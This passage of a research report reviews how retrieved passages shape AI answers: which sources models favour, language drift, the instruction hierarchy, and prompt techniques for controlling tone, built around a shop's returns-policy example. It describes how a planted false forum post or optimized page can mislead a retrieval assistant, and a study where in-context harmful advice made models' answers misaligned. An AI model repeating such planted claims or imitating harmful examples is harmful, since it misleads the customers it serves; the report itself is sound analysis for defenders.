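*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* reports almost the opposite. When a human passage and the model's own paraphrase of it gave the same answer, GPT-3.5 named its own version as its source in 57% to 59% of comparisons, and a larger Llama 2 model did so in 41% to 52%. Position mattered more; GPT-3.5 chose the first passage over 70% of the time. When the model's version contained a false answer and the human passage contained the true one, both models gave the true answer 67% to 81% of the time.

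The two papers used quite different passages.

| | *Blinded by Generated Contexts* | *LLMs are Biased Evaluators…* |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written passage | Written from the question | Paraphrased from the human passage |
| Human passage | Top search result, about 100 words cut from an article | The original of the paraphrase |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 (70B) |
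| How the researchers identified the chosen passage | By the answer given | By the answer given, or by asking the model if both passages had the same answer |

A paraphrase keeps the original passage's content, while a passage written from the question can answer it directly. Tan and colleagues measured how closely passages matched the question using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. On a set of trivia questions, generated passages averaged 0.37 and retrieved ones 0.18. The model's preference for generated passages tended to be stronger where this gap was larger.

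In the returns case, the customer wrote, "My headphones stopped working after five weeks. Can I get my money back?" Suppose the forum post reads, "After five weeks you won't get your money back. They only take headphones back for 30 days." The question and the post share 7 of their 21 distinct words, for a similarity of 0.33. The policy passage shares none of the customer's words, so its similarity is 0. To use it, the model has to infer that the customer is "the Purchaser", that broken headphones have "a defect" and that five weeks is less than sixty days.

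Models also rely more on passages that are complete. Retrieved passages often begin or end in the middle of a discussion because software cuts articles into pieces. To test whether this matters, Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages and cut them in the same way. GPT-3.5 followed complete generated passages about seven times as often as retrieved ones, but about three times as often when the generated passages were cut. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the ratio fell from about four to one to less than two to one.

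A further experiment in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators* supports this explanation. When GPT-3.5 chose between human-written passages and passages generated from the question and its answer, it picked the generated ones 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on a second dataset. The larger Llama model picked them only 38% and 57% of the time, which doesn't fit with the strong preference that Tan and colleagues found in smaller Llama models. The test used only 100 passages.

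Asking a model which passage it used may also give unreliable results. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models one paragraph on each side of controversial yes-or-no questions, in both orders, and recorded which paragraph the answer agreed with. They also asked the models whether a paragraph was persuasive, and found little correlation between the two measures. The near-even choices between paraphrases depend on the models' own reports, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons of true and false passages, where the answer showed which passage the model chose.

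On balance, how closely a passage fits the question seems to matter more than how fluent it is. The machine paraphrases differed measurably in style, as GPT-2 could predict them much more easily than the human originals, but they had little advantage. Yang and colleagues similarly found that replacing a passage with a machine paraphrase raised accuracy by only 0.6 points for Mistral and 1.8 for Llama. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old.

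### Pages written for the model to repeat

Whoever writes a web page chooses its style as well as its claims. Companies that want AI systems to mention them can rewrite their pages to try to make this more likely, which marketers call generative engine optimization.

The experiments on passages hint at what might help a company that wants a model's answer to name its product or link to its page. However, they measured a different outcome: which answer the model gave and whether it was right. Simpler prose seems unlikely to help, since Mistral lost almost as many right answers with it as it gained. A page that repeats the likely question and answers it fully in one place seems more promising. A prestigious web address did not reliably help. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a fake Wikipedia address raised Llama's accuracy by 2.3 points and a fake Twitter address by 1.3, while Mistral gained more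 from the Twitter address (1.0 points against 0.1).

Somebody who wants to spread a false claim has the same freedom. The forum post about the 30 days can mislead the assistant without a hidden command, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would miss it. A filter for suspicious style would not work well either, because honest help pages also follow a direct question with a complete answer. The shop would do better to control which sources its search program can use. It could also publish its own policy as questions and answers, so that the true passage fits the customer's question at least as closely as the false one.

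## When does retrieved text override the system prompt?

Retrieved text overrides the system prompt only when the prompt gives an explicit instruction about form, the text departs from that instruction, and the answer follows the text or breaks the instruction in some other way. For example, if a shop's system prompt asks for short, friendly sentences, but its assistant retrieves the returns policy and replies in the policy's legal prose, the policy has overridden the prompt.

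Models also break instructions when the prompt contains no retrieved passages, so a test for overrides needs a baseline, as a test for convergence does. Experiments on language drift come closest to providing one, though they examine which language the model writes in rather than its register.

### Answers in the wrong language

In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA, MuSiQue and DuReader datasets. GPT-4o translated the questions, answers, instructions and passages into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and people checked the translations. Human annotators had marked the passages as relevant, so search errors did not affect the results.

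In each test, the query, the instructions and four exemplars (worked questions and answers) were in the target language, and the prompt included an instruction to answer in that language. Only the language of the passages varied. The design matches the paraphrase control, except that the passages were translated instead of paraphrased. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers on HotpotQA that were in the target language.

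| Target language | English passages | Chinese passages | Arabic passages | Russian passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Chinese | 68.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Arabic | 85.4 | 88.4 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 85.1 | 86.8 | 89.5 |

Switching from Chinese to English passages lowered the share of Chinese answers from 92.0% to 68.4%. Since 8% of answers were in the wrong language even with Chinese passages, the English passages account for about 24 of the 32 failures per 100 answers. The other model, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, still answered in Chinese only 78.0% of the time with English passages.

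Li and colleagues argue that the models understood the passages and slipped into the wrong language only while writing. To check, they translated the stray answers back into the target language and scored them again with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. With Chinese as the target and English passages, translation raised the average score from 0.182 to 0.263, recovering about half of the gap to the 0.341 scored with Chinese passages. It also recovered about half of the loss for Arabic and all of it for Russian. The argument therefore holds well for Russian, but in Chinese and Arabic the models also seem to have made worse use of foreign passages.

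The models often began in the target language and switched to English partway through. Li and colleagues found this by reading the models' step-by-step reasoning, although their tables record only whether an answer was in the right language. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which studies non-English questions with English passages, offers the explanation that a wrong-language token early in the answer makes later ones more likely, much as one formal word makes others more likely in the "commence" example.

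### The pull towards English

When a model given Russian passages and told to write Chinese used the wrong language, it usually answered in English, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. If it had simply been imitating the passages, it would have answered in Russian. On DuReader, for example, English made up 98.4% of Llama's wrong-language answers in one pairing of Chinese and Russian. The pattern has exceptions, and in one pairing of Arabic and Russian, English made up only 24.4% of Qwen's wrong-language answers.

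The first table gives a rough way to separate the effect of imitation from that of this fallback. With Chinese as the target, Arabic or Russian passages lowered scores by 12 to 14 points, mostly because the models answered in English. English passages lowered scores by a further 9 to 11 points, a rough estimate of imitation's added effect. The split is less clear on the other datasets. English passages were the most disruptive in 14 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and non-English target, but on DuReader, Russian passages disrupted Llama's Chinese slightly more than English ones did.

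Li and colleagues attribute the fallback to training data in which English is by far the most common language. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which Russian passages would weaken the evidence for a Chinese answer and the model would revert to English. It also explains why English answers hardly suffered, whatever language the passages were in.

Register may work the same way, though nobody seems to have tested it. A retrieved legal passage could weaken an instruction to be friendly without making the answer sound legal. The assistant would then revert to the informational style that most models drift towards, and an operator who looked only for legal phrases would miss the override.

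When the target language and the passages were both Russian, adding the four Russian exemplars raised ROUGE from 0.193 to 0.373 but lowered the share of Russian answers from 99.1% to 89.5%. This drop is harder to explain, because the whole prompt was in Russian and the model had no other language to imitate.

Names may explain some of the stray answers. Li and colleagues sorted the stray answers on HotpotQA by type and found that between 55% and 74% on average involved a name spelled or transliterated differently. Many answers in that dataset are little more than a name, such as that of the novelist Howard Fast. If the exemplars taught the model to give short answers, and it wrote the name in Latin letters, a language check could easily count the answer as English. *Distill Where the Student Goes* excludes strings of under ten characters from the language check it uses in training, because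 the classifier is unreliable on them.

The same problem could inflate the effect of English passages. Copying a phrase such as "Howard Fast" from an English passage into a Chinese answer is a much smaller fault than replying to a Chinese customer in English. The drop from 92.0% to 68.4% probably includes both kinds of error.

These models are also old and small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading model from 2026. *CURE-Med* (2026) shows that size alone does not prevent drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model from 2025, answered medical questions in the right language only 1.90% of the time for Amharic and 2.15% for Yoruba. That benchmark tests medical reasoning rather than retrieval, so it shows that a model can often fail to answer in a less common language even without a foreign passage in its context.

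### Length, format and keywords

An operator might specify more than the language of a response. *Toward General Instruction-Following Alignment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces FollowRAG, a benchmark of about 2,800 questions, each with retrieved passages and one to four constraints. The 22 types of constraint cover language, length, structure, keywords and other features that a program can check. GPT-4o worked the constraints into the user's query, so FollowRAG tests users' instructions rather than system prompts.

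The models kept few of the constraints. The table gives the average percentage kept.

| Model | Base | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with VIF-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2 | 15.0 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 19.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.2 | 14.7 | 36.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 32.0 | 19.8 | 39.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on chat transcripts and question-answering datasets made three of the four models worse at following constraints, although it made all four better at answering the questions.

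VIF-RAG is the researchers' own method for producing training data. One annotator wrote 15 instructions for each of four kinds of constraint (format, meaning, knowledge and vocabulary). Software combined them, and GPT-4 Turbo reworded them and wrote code to check whether an answer followed them. The researchers then attached the instructions to chat requests and to questions with retrieved passages, had GPT-4 Turbo write answers, and discarded examples that failed the checks. This produced over 100,000 examples.

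Training on this data raised the scores by 19 to 28 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while answer correctness changed by two points at most. The gains were much smaller on IFEval, a similar test without passages, where the strict score for individual instructions rose from 43.3% to 48.8% for Llama and from 38.4% to 46.3% for Mistral. Training models to follow instructions with passages present therefore seems to matter. However, VIF-RAG took its questions from the training sets of the four datasets that FollowRAG uses, so the gains might be smaller on a company's own documents.

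Dong and colleagues also varied the number of passages. Adding one passage lowered the scores of the ordinarily fine-tuned models by more than 6%, and with ten passages Qwen1.5-14B lost over 10%. The models trained with VIF-RAG lost less than 3% with the first passage, and their scores stayed fairly stable as more were added.

This shows that passages can weaken instructions about form, but not that the models imitated the passages. The extra text may have distracted them, or fine-tuning on question-answering datasets may have trained them to give a bare answer whenever a prompt contains passages, regardless of other instructions. A paraphrase control could test for imitation. For example, the instruction could forbid bullets while the model receives the same text either in bullets or in paragraphs.

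Newer and larger models do far better. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from real company systems. Each prompt combined several constraints with passages that included irrelevant material on similar topics. On this part of the benchmark, the models followed between 75.5% and 83.8% of the constraints, but the best model followed all of them in only 26.8% of its answers.

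Miao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that models struggle to combine requirements, but it could also arise if models fail each constraint independently. A model that keeps each constraint 83.8% of the time, independently of the others, would keep all seven constraints 29% of the time (0.838⁷ ≈ 0.29) and all eight 24% of the time. The weakest model's figures, 75.5% and 12.3%, also fit seven or eight constraints.

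Within the Qwen3 family, the larger reasoning model kept more of the constraints, with 83.8% at 235 billion parameters and 75.5% at 8 billion. For persona constraints, the category closest to register, the scores were 82.2% and 70.1%. But the benchmark has no version without passages, so these figures include failures that would have happened anyway.

### What the instruction hierarchy covers

Developers try to make system prompts reliable by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's instructions and both outrank any instructions in retrieved documents. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in a study of system prompt robustness, compare this hierarchy to privilege levels in computing, except that no program enforces it. The model learns the hierarchy from examples and can fail to apply it.

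Models can fail to follow a system prompt even when nothing competes with it. Mu and colleagues added up to 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each telling the model to output certain text under certain conditions. The prompts contained no conflicting instructions or long documents, yet the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, approached zero as the number of rules grew. Real system prompts in the study had 5.1 such rules on average. An operator with a long list of rules may wrongly blame retrieved passages for failures.

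The researchers also moved IFEval's constraints on form into the system prompt and left the task in the user's message. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on this version and o3-mini scored 93.8%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2%, and 83.8% after further training on realistic system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers.

Direct conflicts show more clearly which instructions a model prioritizes. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as formal or casual tone, English or Spanish, and bullet points or paragraphs. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Without a conflict, each of the eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. With a conflict, obedience to the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

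To measure the system prompt's own authority, they compared this with a version that had both instructions in the user's message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 points more often when it came from the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B followed it less often when it came from the system prompt, by 29 and 15 points. Within the Gemma 4 family, the advantage of the system prompt was about zero in the smallest model tested and grew with model size.

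The two models in the language drift experiments were Qwen2.5-7B and a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, so both probably give unusually little weight to the system prompt. Models that prioritize it more strongly might drift less.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then studied the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user when the user and the system prompt conflict. A simple classifier using the activations from just before the model began to write predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompt scored 0.80. Adding a suitable vector to the activations raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts, though some of the altered answers were shorter or less coherent.

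### Does hierarchy training reach style?

These conflicts were all between instructions, and none involved a retrieved passage. This suggests why the hierarchy might not stop passages from influencing a model's style. The training teaches a model which of two instructions to obey, but the returns policy contains no instruction about how to write, so the model has no conflict to resolve. It may learn to ignore the line "Reply in formal legal English" in a document and still copy the formal legal English in which the document is written.

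No study here tests this argument, so it remains an inference. The language drift results partly support it, because models strayed from the target language even though the retrieved passages contained no instructions. But a weak instruction hierarchy would explain those failures just as well as a strong one that doesn't cover style.

However, some evidence suggests that training aimed at instructions can also help models resist text that mostly sets an example. Mu and colleagues also tried to distract models with 5 to 20 demonstrations of unrelated tasks, either translation or role-play. Their further training on system prompts and user requests raised Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on this test from 61.9% to 81.0%. But the result depended on the training method. The supervised stage alone lowered the rate to 29.2%, while preference training alone raised it to 83.3%. Demonstrations of translation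 are also closer to instructions than a returns policy is, since each one contains a request.

The results for VIF-RAG suggest that some of the benefit depends on training with instructions and passages together. Mistral-7B scored 38.4% on FollowRAG after training separately on a well-known set of complex instructions and on questions with passages, and 47.4% after training on examples that combined the two. But the instructions constrained features such as length and keywords, so these results don't show that either kind of training preserves tone.

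Researchers could test this argument directly on Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the formal and casual pair from the 41 conflicts. The system prompt would ask for a casual tone, and the researchers would then add either a user instruction to write formally or a formal passage that contains no instructions. If Gemma kept the casual tone much more often than Llama when given the instruction, but no more often when given the passage, the result would support the argument.

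### Conditions that favour an override

| Condition | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Exemplars in the prompt | Fairly strong for language, but from small models |
| More retrieved text | Moderate, from small fine-tuned models |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Conflicting |
| A vague instruction | Weak |
| A longer answer | Weak, with no steady trend |
| Position of the passages | None in these studies |

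Exemplars have the most consistent effect. For Llama-3-8B, they lowered the share of answers in the target language in all 36 combinations of dataset, passage language and non-English target. They also made foreign-language passages more harmful. Replacing Chinese passages with English ones on HotpotQA lowered that share by 9.8 points without exemplars (from 98.1% to 88.3%) and by 23.6 points with them. This is surprising, since the exemplars were in the target language. Li and colleagues suggest that exemplars lead to longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to drift into another language. Short answers consisting of names could also produce the effect, so exemplars of friendly replies wouldn't necessarily make an assistant less friendly.

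FollowRAG scores fell as the number of retrieved passages rose from zero to one and then to ten, which is evidence that the amount of retrieved text matters. Part of the drop came with the first passage, so cutting ten passages to five may help less than an operator would hope. How the text is presented may matter too. In tests by Mu and colleagues, demonstrations spread over several turns generally distracted models more than the same number in a single message, and adding more demonstrations increased the difficulty only when they were spread over turns. Retrieved passages usually arrive together, which is the less harmful arrangement.

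Step-by-step reasoning may help, because it gives the model a chance to reread its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 passed 69.0% of the distraction tests, compared with 48.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model followed more of the output constraints than the standard version (86.2% against 83.6%), but the two did equally well on persona.

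A long stretch of English reasoning just before a German answer could still pull the answer towards English, as English passages do. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that current models learn to reason mostly in English. The model they tested did so by default even when the query and the documents were in German. Forcing it to reason in German worked better than forcing it to reason in French, but no better than leaving it to reason in English. They measured how well the system answered, not whether its language drifted, so their results do not rule out a pull towards English.

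In the one direct measurement, compliance with the instruction did not decline steadily as answers got longer, even though a longer answer gives a model more opportunities to depart from it. When the target language was Chinese and the passages were in English, Llama-3-8B stayed in Chinese in 68.5% of answers shorter than 50 tokens and 73.3% of those longer than 200. When the passages were in Arabic, the figure rose from 66.7% for the shortest answers to 81.4% for mid-length ones, then fell to 62.5% for the longest. The longest group contained only 15 to 20 answers for each passage language, so its percentages are unreliable.

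The effect of passage position is untested here. Earlier experiments found that models favour facts from whichever of two passages comes first, but those results don't show whether an instruction about tone has less effect when 5,000 tokens of policy separate it from the answer.

A retrieved returns policy can plausibly override "be friendly" much more easily than "use no more than 40 words". But vague instructions like the first are the hardest to study, and researchers have mostly tested instructions they can check. Mu and colleagues, for example, counted "respond only in English" as a rule but excluded "respond humorously". In EnterpriseRAG, 11 of the 13 models kept fewer of the persona constraints than of the output constraints, which fits the idea that looser instructions are easier to override. However, the difference may come partly from the scoring, because a language model judged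 some constraints and fixed rules checked others.

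## How well can prompts control the style of the answer?

An operator whose assistant writes like a contract will probably start by rewording the prompt, which requires no training or changes to the documents. Prompts control length, layout and the use of particular words fairly well, but tone and small grammatical choices less well. Most of the evidence comes from tasks without retrieved passages, so it doesn't show how well a technique would work when the model is also given a document such as a returns policy.

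### Naming the style

The simplest technique is to name the style, as in "be friendly". In the "commence" example, an instruction like this lowered the log-odds of the formal word, but by less than the passages had raised them.

The instruction also has to counteract the model's own habits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written by language models contained 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays written by people. When three models edited human drafts, the number of pronouns fell by 40% to 60%. A friendly support answer needs "you" and "we", so the model's habits and the returns policy both make the answer less friendly than the operator wants.

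In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. One prompt asked the models to improve the story, one only to rewrite it, and one to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. When asked only to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 measured style features in the same direction. Words became longer and vocabulary more varied, while contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer. Asking the models to preserve the voice made these changes 32% smaller but did not reverse them.

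About two thirds of the shift therefore remained, even though the informal text in the prompt supported the instruction. In the shop's case, the text in the prompt is formal and conflicts with the instruction.

Naming a reading level gives the model a more definite target, but models often miss it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reviews studies in which prompts moved text towards the requested level without reliably reaching it, and often changed the meaning. *MedReadCtrl* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude models had moderate control over the reading level of medical texts. Their errors were larger at higher levels, which suggests that a shop asking for simple language has the easier task. Llama 3 hardly adjusted without special training.

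Operators can also replace "friendly" with rules that software can check, such as a maximum length or a list of forbidden words, but models may not follow every rule if there are too many. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 such rules at once. With 80 rules or more, no model ever followed all of them, whether the rules were written as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

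### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant material

A prompt can also tell the model to ignore part of its context. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (*Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, 2025) tested this on what they call expression leakage, in which an irrelevant happy or sad sentence changes the emotional tone of the model's output.

The models had to complete a phrase such as "Her passion is". In the control condition, they received only the phrase. In the others, the phrase followed an unrelated sentence that was happy ("I received a heartfelt compliment from a stranger"), neutral ("I walked down the hallway") or sad ("I lost my keys on the way here"). The researchers wrote 60 sets of these prompts by hand and used software to assemble another 200 from web text.

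A classifier trained on tweets then estimated the sentiment of the first sentence of each output. For the happy and sad prompts, the leakage rate is

leakage rate = share of cases where P(added sentiment) is higher than in the control output

A rate of 0.5 means no leakage, because the probability would rise in about half the cases by chance if the added sentence had no effect. All 12 models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, scored between 0.61 and 0.82. Larger models within a family generally leaked less.

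Köprü and colleagues then repeated the test on the six instruction-tuned models, this time starting each prompt with an instruction to ignore anything irrelevant to the request.

| Model | Hand-written set: without the line | With it | Automatic set: without the line | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
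| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The line made no consistent difference. On the hand-written set, leakage fell in two models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. The largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B, may be due to chance, because a rate based on 120 happy and sad prompts has a standard error of about 0.04. On the automatic set, the same model's leakage rose. Average leakage across the six models stayed at 0.70 on the hand-written set and rose from 0.74 to 0.77 on the automatic one.

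Köprü and colleagues write in their introduction that targeted prompting can reduce leakage, especially in instruction-tuned models, but in their abstract they write that prompting cannot. Their tables support the abstract, although "cannot" is too strong a conclusion because they tested only one generic instruction on models of at most 8 billion parameters.

The measure also ignores the size of a shift, so a rise in the probability of a sad output from 0.30 to 0.31 counts as much as a rise from 0.30 to 0.90. *It's How You Ask* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the effect in longer texts. When users' requests contained more hedges and expressive adjectives, the emails that models wrote contained about 50% more hedges and 58% more expressive adjectives. Job applications also picked up these features, but resignation letters did not.

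It is also debatable whether the added sentences were irrelevant. In one example, the input was "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals" and the model continued with a dark secret about the woman's husband. A person asked to finish that text might well do the same, because it reads like one story. The model may not have treated the first sentence as irrelevant.

This matters more for retrieval, where the passage is usually relevant. The shop's assistant needs the returns policy and should ignore only its style, so an instruction to ignore irrelevant information wouldn't apply. "Use the facts in the documents but not their wording" is closer to what the operator wants, but the experiment didn't test an instruction that specific. The prompt to consider the intent behind sarcastic passages was more specific than the one to ignore irrelevant information, and its effect varied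 widely between models.

### Repeating the instruction after the passages

The system prompt usually comes first, so thousands of tokens of documents may separate it from the answer. Repeating the style instruction after the documents puts it right before the answer.

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed pairs of incompatible instructions inside realistic texts, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, a file and a page of notes. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, followed the operator's instruction 76% to 85% of the time when the instructions stood alone, but only 46% to 70% of the time inside the longer texts, possibly because the instruction was then a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt.

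*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) tested repeating an instruction when nothing conflicted with it. Seven open models answered 300 medical multiple-choice questions and were told to write eight sections in a set order. The instruction appeared in the system prompt, before the question, after it, or in several of these places.

| Position of the instruction | Answers that passed all eight checks |
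|---|---|
| System prompt | 88.8% |
| Before the question | 92.6% |
| After the question | 89.3% |
| System prompt and before the question | 91.5% |
| System prompt and after the question | 94.5% |
| Before and after the question | 93.5% |
| All three | 93.2% |

Adding a second copy of the instruction at the end helped, but moving the only copy there did not help much. When the first copy was in the system prompt, the second cut the failure rate from 11.2% to 5.5%. A third copy brought no further improvement.

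The improvement was often too small for a reader to notice. Lavrenko compared 30 pairs of answers in which only the version with the extra copy had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which version was which. Lavrenko saw no difference in 20 pairs and judged the version with the extra copy better in the other ten. Repetition also made one problem more common: the models committed to an answer before the section meant for it 2.3% of the time with two copies, compared with 1.5% with one.

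These were rules about structure, and only a short question separated the copies. The second copy might be more useful if a long policy separated them, because the first would be further from the answer. *MGAL* (2026), in which models fill gaps in long documents, found that performance improved as the instructions moved closer to the gap. But repeating an instruction as vague as "be friendly" might do little, since it would be no clearer the second time.

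An instruction's wording may affect compliance more than its position does. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested four positions for identical instructions about how to carry out a task. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instructions were in a tool's description to 65% when they were repeated. But an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its position did. An operator might therefore gain more from rewriting a vague instruction than from repeating it.

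### Marking passages as quoted data

Tags around a passage, or a line such as "The following is an extract from a legal document", indicate that someone else wrote it. Under the Bayesian account, this should make the model less likely to treat its answer as a continuation of the passage. Boundary markers made models less likely to mix pasted text with the user's comments.

The closest evidence on imitation comes from research on harmful advice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model the same bad financial advice in eight formats and measured how often the model's answers became misaligned. Each rate is based on 128 outputs.

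| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as examples | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, as examples of what not to do | 0% |
| Questions and answers, as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| Neutral documents, with or without a header | 0% |
| A log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

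Presenting the questions and answers as case reports almost eliminated the imitation. This suggests that how much a model imitates a text depends on what the prompt implies the text is for, so prompts may also help control imitation of retrieved documents. But the experiment used only one set of advice, and safety training teaches models to reject harmful advice, not legal prose.

The last two rows suggest one way marking can fail. An operator who writes "follow the documents below" wants the assistant to apply the shop's rules, but a model could also read the instruction as a request to imitate the documents' style. It is safer to write "answer using the facts in the documents".

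Marking probably has less effect on the choice of individual words. Contextual entrainment requires only that a word appear in the prompt, and "reimbursement" would still be in the prompt if the policy had a tag around it.

*TA-RAG* proposes going further by annotating each passage before it enters the prompt. A note might suggest "person living with HIV" where a clinical document has "HIV patient", or add guidance on simplifying a difficult paragraph. The model would then see an alternative alongside the source's wording. The paper does not test the idea experimentally.

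### Showing exemplars

A prompt can show the style with examples instead of describing it. Adding a few friendly replies as earlier assistant turns should make the next reply friendlier, because models strongly imitate those turns.

*Show and Tell* (Bohr, 2025) compared examples with instructions on a programming task. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a data file checker 40 times under each of four system prompts. One prompt was empty, one told the model to write the minimum code that works, one contained two short sample functions, and one combined the instructions with the samples. The model then had to revise its code to make it more readable, maintainable and robust.

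| System prompt | Tokens in the first version | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Exemplars | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% |

Instructions shortened the first version by 57% and exemplars by only 20%, but combining them worked best. Nearly all the programs still ran correctly. Bohr also concludes that instructions limit later growth and exemplars do not. The evidence for this is weak, because programs written with instructions gained fewer tokens than those written with exemplars but grew by a larger percentage (last column, calculated from Bohr's figures).

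Models can also copy unintended features of the exemplars. With the two sample functions in the prompt, the model wrote an average of 4.4 functions per file, compared with 3.2 without them. If every friendly exemplar in the shop's prompt begins with "Sorry about", the assistant may apologise to customers who only want to know the opening hours.

Wang and colleagues measured how much five writing samples helped models imitate an author's prose. For each imitation, a classifier picked the five most likely authors. When GPT-4o imitated Enron emails, the five included the imitated author 29% of the time without samples and 60% with them. For blogs, the rate rose from 17% to 39%.

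When the samples covered the same topic as the new email, the classifier's success unexpectedly fell from 69% to 36%, averaged over three models. But a separate measure based on explicit features of style barely changed (72% to 70%). The classifier also relies on topic, so the drop may be weak evidence about style. It is therefore unclear whether a shop should use the same examples for every query or search for ones on the customer's subject.

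Having the model describe a sample's register before imitating it may also help. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) found that this improved rewrites, mainly by preserving the meaning of the original text. But in the language drift experiments, exemplars made models less consistent about which language they answered in.

### Extracting facts first and writing second

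The model can also work in two steps. It first lists the facts that answer the question, for example:

- Fault reported within 60 days
- Repair, replacement or refund
- The shop chooses
- Not if misused

The model then writes the reply from the list. The list has hardly any sentence structure to imitate, and making it lets the model replace legal terms before it starts the reply.

If both steps happen in one response, the policy remains in the context and can still affect the wording. The list may also copy the policy's language. If the model lists "reimbursement at Company's sole discretion", the legal phrase is then closer to the answer than it was in the policy.

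Removing the source's style doesn't give the answer the right style. When Wang and colleagues gave models only a summary and no writing samples, the AI detector classed fewer than 5% of the results as human on every dataset. A shop that removes the source's style would probably still need instructions or examples to make the reply friendly.

The first step can also lose facts. If the list omits "not if misused", the second step may promise a refund to a customer who dropped her headphones in the bath. In the tests with reworded passages, the correctness of Qwen2.5-72B's answers varied slightly more when it wrote notes first, so an operator should check the answers' accuracy as well as their tone.

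### A worked example

This example is constructed, and nobody has run it. The shop's system prompt says, "You are the support assistant of an online shop. Answer using the facts in the documents." The retrieved passage is the returns policy, under which "the Purchaser shall be entitled to repair, replacement or reimbursement". The weak style instruction is "Use a friendly tone." The stronger one sets limits:

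1. Write at most three sentences, each with no more than 25 words.
2. Call the customer "you" and the shop "we".
3. Use at least one contraction, such as "we'll".
4. Do not use "Purchaser", "Company", "shall", "entitled", "pursuant" or "reimbursement".
5. Do not copy more than four words in a row from the documents.
6. Include every condition that affects the customer.

Software can check the first five limits, but a person or another model has to check the sixth. The legal reply to the headphones customer breaks the first five, and the friendly one meets all six. This reply also meets all six, but it isn't friendly: "You reported the fault within 60 days. We'll repair, replace or refund the item, at our choice. This does not apply if you misused it." The shop should therefore keep "Use a friendly tone" alongside the limits and judge warmth separately.

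To compare the two instructions, the shop could take 200 past questions that the policy answers and have somebody write a plain-English version of the policy with the same facts. Running each question with both instructions and both versions of the policy would give 800 answers. Raters who don't know which prompt produced an answer would score its formality, F, and check its facts. The shop could then calculate

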